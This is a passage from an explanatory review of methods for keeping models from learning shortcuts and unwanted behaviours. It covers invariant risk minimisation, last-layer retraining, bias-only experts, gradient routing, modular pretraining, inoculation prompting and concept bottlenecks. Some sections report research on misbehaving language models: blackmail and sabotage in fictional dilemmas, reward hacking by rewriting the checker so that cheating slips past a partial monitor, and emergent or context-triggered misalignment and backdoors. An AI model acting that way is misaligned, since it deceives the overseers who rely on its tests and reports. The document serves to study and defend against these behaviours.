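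On the two-hospital data, however, IRM would fail. The best predictor that uses both cues gives exactly the right probabilities at each hospital, so making its output stronger or weaker wouldn't help at either one, and its penalty is zero. A predictor that adds or subtracts 1.73 according to the lungs and ignores the hospital also has zero penalty, because the lungs are equally reliable at both hospitals. But its loss is higher, so IRM would select the two-cue predictor, which the team is trying to replace. In the digit experiment, colour didn't reveal which training source an image came from, so no predictor that relied on colour could give the right probabilities for both sources.

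*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features keep the same relationship to the label everywhere and others vary. In the linear case, IRM removes the varying features only if there are more training sources than varying features, even with unlimited data from each source. In the nonlinear case, the paper proves that a predictor exists that comes close to minimising the IRM objective and behaves well on the training sources, but acts like an ordinarily trained model on sources that differ enough from them. If the correlations reverse in those sources, its accuracy is almost zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find this predictor, and in the digit experiment IRM learned a much better predictor from only two sources.

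### Retraining only the last layer

A network may recognise cloudy lungs but give them too little weight in its final layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, retrains that layer on a small set of examples, with equal numbers from each group, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Retraining is quick, and only the small set needs group labels. In the original experiments, a set a quarter of the size of the training data gave results similar to those of group DRO.

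The method can't recover a cue that earlier layers have lost. The retraining examples should also be new to the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, tested DFR with examples the network had already seen. On most of its datasets, DFR had 32 images, eight from each group, all taken from the original training set. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so there was almost no loss to learn from, and the gains were mostly modest. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, some of which the network still misclassified, and accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7%.

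### Guessing the groups

Often nobody has recorded the cue. Just Train Twice first trains a weak model, treats the examples it gets wrong as stand-ins for the neglected groups, and trains a final model with extra weight on them. The first model is weak because a stronger one might memorise every example and make no mistakes. On the two-hospital data, a first model that followed the hospital rule would misclassify exactly the 1,000 scans in the two small groups, and counting each of them nine times would give all four groups equal weight.

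The method assumes that the first model's mistakes come from the shortcut. If that model had used the lungs, it would have misclassified the 1,500 patients whose lungs are misleading. Counting those patients nine times would make clear lungs look like evidence of pneumonia. Mislabeled scans would also receive extra weight. The team still needs some scans with known groups to check whether the second model is better.

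Delzer and Bender tried to recover groups by clustering heatmaps of what each network used, a method called SpRAy. It worked almost perfectly when the unwanted cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a watermark's opacity on photographs of faces, only 20% of the images in one of the small groups it found belonged there. When the cue was gender, they got no usable groups, and the clusters often followed background colour instead. They also had to draw most of the cluster boundaries by hand, because automatic clustering rarely worked.

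### How the methods compare

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose their own datasets, baselines and tuning. Independent benchmarks that run many methods through the same tests have had mixed results. In some, including a 2021 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, ordinary training did as well as the special methods or better. Small gains in a paper that proposes a method therefore deserve some suspicion. Sagawa and colleagues' gains are harder to dismiss because they were large and ordinary training went through the same search over penalties and stopping times.

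Delzer and Bender compared five methods under much harsher conditions. They used nine versions of five image datasets, and in eight of those versions the training set had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes, then has a teacher judge whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label.

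Averaging their results over the nine versions gives:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD has the best averages, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, and the other methods had no such teacher. DFR had no new examples, and group DRO started from networks that already fitted their training data. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Even CFKD failed on one set of tissue images, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't work out why.

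Tuning can select a poor model or setting when the validation set has few minority examples. In eight of the nine versions, each minority group had only two validation images. A model that is right on 30% of such a group has a 9% chance of getting both images right, so about nine in 100 such models would look perfect on that group in validation. On the follicle images, the search selected a P-ClArC setting that scored 76.6% in the test, although changing one option would have given 81.1%. A team with so few minority validation images should probably collect more before trying more methods.

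### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites experiments that found this, and it matches Hill's experience with the knee X-rays. This effect can occur even if training always finds the best predictor.

Suppose that at both hospitals 88% of ill patients and 12% of healthy ones have a printed label in the corner of the scan, regardless of how their lungs look. The label adds or subtracts 1.99 from the log-odds of illness, compared with 2.20 for the hospital and 1.73 for the lungs. Any two of these outweigh the third, so the best predictor chooses the diagnosis that at least two of them support. When the label is misleading, the predictor is still right if the hospital and the lungs both indicate the correct diagnosis, which happens 76.5% of the time.

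Now the team balances the hospitals, which leaves only the label and the lungs as cues. The label is the stronger of the two, so it decides every case, and accuracy when the label is misleading falls from 76.5% to 0%. Before the balancing, the lungs decided the diagnosis whenever the hospital and the label disagreed. Worst-group accuracy by hospital and diagnosis has risen to 88%, so the change looks like a success by the team's main measure.

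The team could balance both cues together, but this would split the 10,000 scans into eight groups, the smallest with about 60 scans. With ten yes-or-no cues there would be 2,048 groups, many of them empty. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a network for using an unwanted cue can suppress useful signals when that cue is entangled with other concepts.

### Training a language model on cases or on reasons

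Attempts to remove a behaviour from a language model can fail in a similar way, improving the test score but changing little elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

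The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. It also made the test less useful as a warning, since a model could pass it while misbehaving in other situations.

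A different dataset had broader effects. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave in the way the test measures. The model did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on an older version of the audit. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

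In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. Their results support this, but the datasets also differed in topic and format, so the principles may not account for all of the improvement. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models were meant to behave, then fine-tuned them on the same demonstrations. The models could still end up with different values, depending on the documents.

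## Confining an unwanted pattern to a separate component or context

A team can let a model learn an unwanted pattern but control where it does so, whereas balancing the data and penalising the model aim to stop it from learning the pattern at all. The team might confine the pattern to a component that it deletes before using the model, or to behaviour that appears only after a particular prompt. This is possible because training changes a model in response to its errors. Once one part of the system accounts for a pattern, few errors remain that would cause the rest to learn it.

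### A fixed component for the hospital

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train two models in turn. The first, a bias-only expert, makes predictions from the unwanted cue alone. They freeze it and train the main model alongside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class $c$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\hat{p}(c) \propto p(c)\,b(c)$$

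Here $b$ is the expert's probability and $p$ is the main model's. The loss applies to the combined prediction $\hat{p}$, but training updates only the main model. The expert is discarded after training.

With two classes, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-odds. In the two-hospital example, the expert contributes 2.20 for every scan from A and −2.20 for every scan from B. The loss is lowest when the total equals the log-odds of the best predictor, so the main model has to supply the difference (rounded here):

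| Scan | Best total | Expert | Left for the main model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, cloudy lungs | 3.93 | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| A, clear lungs | 0.46 | 2.20 | −1.73 |
| B, cloudy lungs | −0.46 | −2.20 | 1.73 |
| B, clear lungs | −3.93 | −2.20 | −1.73 |

Without the expert, the main model depends only on the lungs and is right 85% of the time at any hospital. With the expert, it is right 90% of the time at A and B, so the team could keep the expert for those two hospitals and drop it everywhere else.

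The main model does not learn to rely on the mark because the expert already accounts for it at the start of training. Under log-loss, each scan moves the main model's output in proportion to the gap between the diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and the combined probability. Without the expert, an untrained model gives every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. That adds up to 2,500 predicted cases at A, where there are 4,500, and the shortfall of 2,000 trains the model to associate A's mark with pneumonia. With the expert, the combined prediction at A is already 90%, which gives the correct total of 4,500 and leaves no shortfall. The main model still learns to associate cloudy lungs with pneumonia, because 4,250 of the 5,000 patients with cloudy lungs are ill and the expert predicts only 3,620.

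That surplus of 630 is much smaller than the 1,750 the lungs would have had without the expert. Clark and colleagues mention the drawback that the main model learns less from examples the expert already gets right, which in effect shrinks the training set.

Giving the four groups equal weight would lead to the same predictor here. The expert has an advantage when few examples contradict the cue. In one test, Clark and colleagues added a token to sentence pairs from MNLI that nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. One method gave less weight to the examples the expert got right, but the expert was about equally unsure of every example, so the weights were almost uniform. That method reached 70.4% accuracy when tested with random tokens. Multiplying probabilities reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens.

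### When the cue and the evidence are not independent

Adding the two contributions is correct only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. The invented hospitals satisfy this condition, but real ones might not. If A treats more severe cases, its ill patients have cloudier lungs, and the main model needs the hospital as an input to weigh cloudiness correctly.

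Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks the assumption. In 80% of the examples, the first token matched the label 90% of the time, and in the other 20% it was random. A second token, hidden from the expert, marked which group each example belonged to. The main model learned to recognise the cases where the expert was unreliable and to cancel its contribution by favouring the other classes. Without the expert, the main model was therefore biased against the class indicated by the random token, giving it a probability of 22.5% when an unbiased model would have given it a third.

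Their remedy is to multiply the expert's log-probabilities by a weight that the main model sets for each input, so it can reduce the expert's influence. With this change, the 22.5% rose to 34.5%. But the main model can also set the weight to zero for every input and learn the cue itself, and on some datasets it nearly did. They added a penalty to discourage this.

These refinements produced most of the gains on a more realistic task, answering questions about images, where the most common answer to each type of question differed between the training and test data. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, and simple multiplication only 39.9%. The adjustable weight raised this to 48.7%, and the penalty to 52.1%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the strength of the penalty was chosen using the test set. For BERT on another dataset, down-weighting the easy examples worked better than any version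 with an expert.

An expert also confines only what it predicts. If the only expert is for the hospital, the model would still rely on the printed corner label described earlier instead of the lungs.

### Routing examples to part of a network

A bias-only expert needs a cue that can be separated from the rest of the input. Knowledge of virology or a habit of cheating on tests is harder to isolate, but people can often identify training examples that contain it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses such examples to control which part of a network learns from which data.

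Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how the loss would change with each internal quantity. Gradient routing multiplies these derivatives by factors that the designer sets separately for each example. A factor of 1 leaves learning unchanged, and a factor of 0 blocks it. The factors affect what the network learns from an example but not its prediction on that example. Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, train the network while steering updates from unwanted examples mostly into those neurons, and then delete the added neurons. A short round of training on wanted data repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

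Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) in every layer. They divide the data into examples a classifier confidently labels unwanted, examples it confidently labels wanted, and everything else.

| Training data | Reserved part during prediction | Reserved part learns | Rest of network learns |
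| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled unwanted | On | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled wanted | Off | No | Yes |

The third row trains the network to work without the reserved part. At the end of training, every reserved parameter is set to zero.

The earlier method blocked derivatives partway through the network, which disturbed the updates of the parameters behind the block and still let some unwanted examples change parameters outside the reserved region. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the derivatives normally and erase those for the protected parameters just before the update.

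### Why unlabelled examples can follow the labelled ones

Routing has an advantage over deleting the labelled unwanted examples mainly because labels are incomplete. After deletion, the whole network still learns from any unwanted examples that were missed. With routing, the reserved part may learn most of the unwanted pattern from those examples instead, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part. Those features also help predict related unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to develop the same features.

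The arithmetic is similar to that of the bias-only expert. If the reserved part already supplies log-odds of 2.20 for some pattern, the network gives an unlabelled example with that pattern a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.50. The error that trains the rest of the network is then 0.10 instead of 0.50.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a language model. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, which they had not routed. In another, they tried to make a small model unlearn stories that mentioned forests or trees. Routing removed more than filtering whenever some of those stories lacked labels, but it made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

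Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine what it learned about Spanish to a part they could delete. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model encountered 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The figure for filtering out the labelled Spanish is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, although the models tested ranged only from 8 to 64 million parameters.

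Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, by measuring how strongly each kind of text would update each part of the network. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved part than English text did. However, the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such a small leak. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The leakage figures are good evidence that confinement works when labels are missing, but why it works is less certain.

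### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers knew the true label of every story. For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so an article about a drug might be labeled as medicine even if it explained a good deal of biology.

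They compared masking with two filters. The weak one removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It also kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. Absorption would predict this, since the reserved neurons could pick up biology from medical articles while the rest of the network learned the medicine.

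The masked model learned more slowly than an ordinary model, which would have needed about 5–6% less computing to match its performance on general subjects. The filtered models did better on general subjects than the unfiltered one, because the computing they saved on biology went to everything else.

Deleting the reserved part also seems to remove the knowledge rather than hide it. Retrained on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps to match an ordinary model at biology. A model that had been trained normally and then had biology removed by a standard unlearning method took 50 steps. These tests measure only how well small models, with 254 million parameters, predict text, so they don't establish that the procedure would remove a dangerous skill from a large model. A user could also supply the missing facts in a prompt.

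### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Deleting sensitive knowledge from a model also takes it away from users who have a good reason to need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each sensitive subject its own module. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small groups of neurons to each layer alongside a large shared core. A vetted virology laboratory could then use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else would use it with the module off.

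When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). Letting the core learn from more of them improves performance on virology but makes the subject harder to remove. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

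The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One GRAM model, with different modules switched on, closely matched five models that Roland and colleagues trained separately on filtered data. This result broadly held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Training a core on general text and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject was simpler and worked about as well.

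The methods' results diverged when the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. They measured removal by a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the subject as well as the model being tested. For a subject they wanted to remove, a lower ratio is better.

| Method, half the labels missing | Compute ratio on removed subjects |
| --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.60 |
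| Filtering | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 |

Filtering and LoRA trained the core on the unlabelled virology text as though it were general text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained them all, and the virology module apparently learned much of the virology. A model with a ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the subject, partly because general knowledge of English helps a model predict text on any subject. Although the ratio fell as models grew, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

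They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an anomalous result on the subject it was supposed to keep. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They consider absorption a possible explanation that still needs direct testing. If a wanted subject and an unwanted one depend on the same knowledge, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

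### Confining a behaviour that a monitor only partly catches

Routing has a further advantage when the unwanted pattern is something a model does to get a better score. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, such as rewriting the test it is supposed to pass. Developers can use a monitor to detect cheating and subtract points, but this trains the model against the monitor, because cheating that the monitor misses still earns a high reward.

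*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with this situation. A model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that checked its solution. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first method. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model stopped using that method but removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of its answers, so a team with only that monitor would have thought the model was honest.

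In their alternative, the monitor has no effect on the reward. The researchers add two adapters to the model, one of them disposable. When the monitor flags an answer, only the disposable adapter learns from it; otherwise both do. The model also trains on a separate set of programming problems with the disposable adapter switched off. During training, the model cheated with trivial checks in up to 38% of answers. Once the researchers deleted the disposable adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When both adapters learned from everything and one was then deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

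The other two kinds of cheating never took hold during training, probably because the model was already earning its reward from the first kind and had little to gain by exploring. Their absence can't explain all the results, because in some smaller experiments the model kept producing cheating that the monitor could not detect, and deleting the disposable adapter removed much of that too. Ward and colleagues offer two further explanations. The disposable adapter may make undetected cheating so likely that the model learns little more from each instance, or it may take a larger share of each update. Only the second is absorption, and they call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory runs, update sizes differed less clearly between the adapters than Shilov's group had found.

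The method can fail if the model comes to cheat in every answer, because the main adapter then has no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the disposable adapter and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to backfire, and did not measure how often that happens in practice. A team with a monitor that rarely misses anything might do better with a penalty, which often led to higher performance on the intended task.

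### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes only the training text, whereas routing requires access to the inside of the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples that include a short instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In the simplest example, a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters learns both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model usually answers in English after training, often still in capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half stopped the model from using Spanish.

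The instruction has a similar effect to the bias-only expert. Suppose that a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001 when nobody has asked for it, and 0.95 when someone has. Without the instruction, a Spanish answer produces a large error, and training reduces it by making the model more likely to use Spanish in general. With the instruction, Spanish is already probable, so training does little to increase the model's tendency to use it. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to produce them.

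Several results support this account. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they bring out the trait strongly before training. Tan's group found that a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the trait gave no protection. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching experiment with a character who writes in capitals worked less well.

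The method also reduces emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated tasks. Tan and colleagues inoculated three datasets with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the resulting models gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions. They still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, so a team that wants to prevent that as well has to inoculate against it too.

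Some traits are hard to inoculate against because the model refuses the instruction or can't follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice, for example, and proposes replacing the prompt with a removable component. Adding the instruction to every example may also be a mistake. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), giving some examples a neutral prompt instead reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one on average across six tests, though not in every test.

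### What remains in an inoculated model

Using a prompt to confine an unwanted trait leaves no separate component to delete after training. The model learns to show the trait in one context, and nobody can specify exactly where that context ends.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* with 90 harmless-looking answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, seven of the ten said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers, though the inoculation failed completely in one. With the training instruction restored,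 the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers for some models and in none for others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters had an effect. Misaligned answers to general questions followed the same pattern more weakly. Their rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the training instruction was added back. The choice of wording matters a great deal, since a second inoculation prompt worked much better and the persona came back only under prompts very close to it.

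Dubiński and colleagues' results also change the interpretation of Betley's earlier control, in which models trained on insecure code intended for teaching did not become broadly misaligned. When they retested such models with questions that also mentioned preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the standard questions. The educational framing had confined much of the misalignment to teaching contexts, which the original test did not include.

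An unwanted pattern can become confined to one context without anyone planning it. After GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe, it gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. A team that dilutes bad data with good data may therefore get a model that passes its tests and misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the bad data.

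It is hard to predict from a prompt's wording whether it will bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activations under a new prompt with those under the training prompt. The more similar the activations were, the more of the trait returned, and their similarity predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in one family of models and did not test whether similar activations cause the trait to return.

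Training a model on answers it wrote itself sometimes helps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned when the prompt included the training instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and two related prompts no longer had any effect. The same change made little difference to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

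Another option is a trigger that users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the description of the trait with a new token whose meaning the model learns. When a user typed the name of the trait, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after standard inoculation, compared with at most 8% with the new token. But a special token does not guarantee that the trait will appear only when the token is present. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses one at an earlier stage of training, and every related cue it tested increased misalignment, although none contained the token.

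If a team can modify the network, confining the unwanted pattern to a component and deleting it therefore looks safer than training with a prompt and later leaving it out. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* compared Ward's adapter method with two kinds of prompt. Models trained with the adapter showed less of the unwanted trait than those trained with either prompt, but two of the three also kept less of the wanted trait. Inoculation still reduces unwanted behaviour in ordinary use, and it is much easier to apply because it works even through a commercial fine-tuning service. A team that relies on it should test the model under the training prompt, its opposite and a range of harmless variations.

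### How much someone has to know in advance

Each of these methods needs some description of the pattern. A bias-only expert needs the cue itself, an inoculation prompt needs words for the trait, and routing needs examples of the pattern. The description can be incomplete. Tan and colleagues blocked a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token". They didn't need to know which token it was or which examples contained it, but they did need to suspect that a backdoor existed.

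Routing also requires that only some examples contain the pattern. The scanner mark is in all 10,000 scans, so the team has no obvious set of scans to route, and a bias-only expert would suit this case better. Much of the evidence that routing works despite missing labels comes from experiments that removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of example repeatedly. Ward's monitors did have consistent blind spots, but these were simple.

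Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent attempt to route without labels. In July 2026 a researcher with a single graphics card tried to identify reward hacking with a steering vector, calculated from the difference in a model's activations between about 20 pairs of cheating and honest programs. Cheating fell to zero, but it also fell to zero with a control vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made cheating solutions into the training data but no ready-made honest ones, so almost any vector could separate the inserted text from the model's own. Without this shortcut, none of the vectors identified cheating accurately enough to be useful, and the researcher concluded that they would not work for routing in realistic settings.

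A second approach used the same kind of pairs only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one biased towards cheating and the other against it, and then trained both on everything. Deleting the first adapter reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%, a fall of about 63%, which is much less than routing achieves with labels. The test used only 32 problems. When the researcher swapped the starting weights, so that deletion removed the supposedly honest adapter, the remaining model cheated 22% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

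## Choosing between hard constraints and soft preferences in a model

Routing and inoculation control where a model learns a pattern. A designer can also build a model that can't use the pattern at all. For example, a network that never receives the patient's record number can't memorise it. This is a hard constraint, which rules out some functions whatever the data contain. A soft preference leaves every function available but penalises some, so the model uses those only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

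### Withheld inputs and their stand-ins

The simplest hard constraint is to withhold an input. If the team crops out the metal token in the corner of each X-ray, the token can no longer affect the prediction, but the model can still identify the hospital from the rest of the scan and use that to make its prediction.

Suppose a network can identify the hospital from the rest of the scan 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the diagnosis. A rule that predicts pneumonia whenever a scan seems to come from A is right when the guess about the hospital and the hospital rule are both right, or both wrong:

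$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

That is still higher than the lung rule's 85%. The lungs would become the stronger cue only if the rest of the image identified the hospital less than 93.75% of the time, and even then the network would use the rest of the image to adjust its confidence. The team can measure that rate in advance by training a network to predict the hospital from the cropped scans.

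### Built-in symmetries

Some constraints apply to how the output changes when the input does. In a simulated molecule, the force on each atom doesn't depend on which way the molecule happens to face in the computer's coordinates. If the force on an atom is 2 units pointing east and we turn the whole molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the force should be 2 units pointing north. A model that always behaves this way is equivariant under rotation. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give the general definition:

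$$f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)\,x) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,f(x)$$

Here $g$ is a transformation such as a rotation, $\rho_{\text{in}}$ describes its effect on the input, and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ describes its effect on the output. The molecule's energy shouldn't change under $g$, a special case called invariance.

Geirhos's network distinguished stars from moons by their location. A network whose output stays the same when a shape moves could not have used location, but it could still have counted white pixels. Building in a symmetry blocks only the cues that its transformation changes. To block the scanner mark this way, the team would need a transformation that turns A's scan of a patient into the scan B's machine would have made, and the team has no formula for one.

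The guarantee also depends on the implementation. Convolutional networks are designed to be equivariant to shifts, but aliasing, an error caused by sampling an image too coarsely, breaks the symmetry. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can be more equivariant than convolutional networks.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as "cloudy lungs" or "enlarged heart", and then predicts the diagnosis from those concept scores alone. A scanner mark in the image can therefore affect the diagnosis only by changing the scores, which a doctor can inspect and correct.

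Unfortunately, the scores can also carry information about the hospital, because they are usually probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. This is called leakage. Suppose a network gives cloudy lungs a score of 0.98 at A and 0.80 at B, and clear lungs a score of 0.20 at A and 0.02 at B. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the four exact values differ, so a flexible final stage can identify the hospital from them and reproduce the best predictor that uses both cues.

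A concept-based model's accuracy may not reveal leakage, in which the final stage relies on extra information in the predicted concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both the concepts and the final task, then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. In a dataset of simple 3D shapes, this made no difference to one model, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points because of leakage. In two other pairs, the leakier models lost 14 and 30 points.

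Rounding the scores and training the two stages separately prevents this kind of leakage, but the concept detector can still learn a shortcut. In the two-hospital example, cloudy lungs are much more common at A than at B, so the scanner mark is a good cue for "cloudy" as well as for pneumonia.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for both problems in a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier given people's labels for 112 concepts in each photograph named the right species at most 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for concept models commonly exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. To find out where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, then trained a simple classifier on the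 scores.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species therefore seems to have come from outside the small patch where a concept such as beak shape is visible. Some of the fall occurred because small patches also make concepts harder to recognise and because the researchers had to change the type of network.

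Even the 33-pixel version learned proxies for the concepts. The usual training labels give every photograph of a species the same concepts, whether or not they are visible. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, so the network often used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. Scores for body concepts peaked near the right part of the body in 18% of cases. Training on labels made for each individual photograph raised this to 46%.

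The scores can also mislead someone who inspects them. In a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the displayed score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time.

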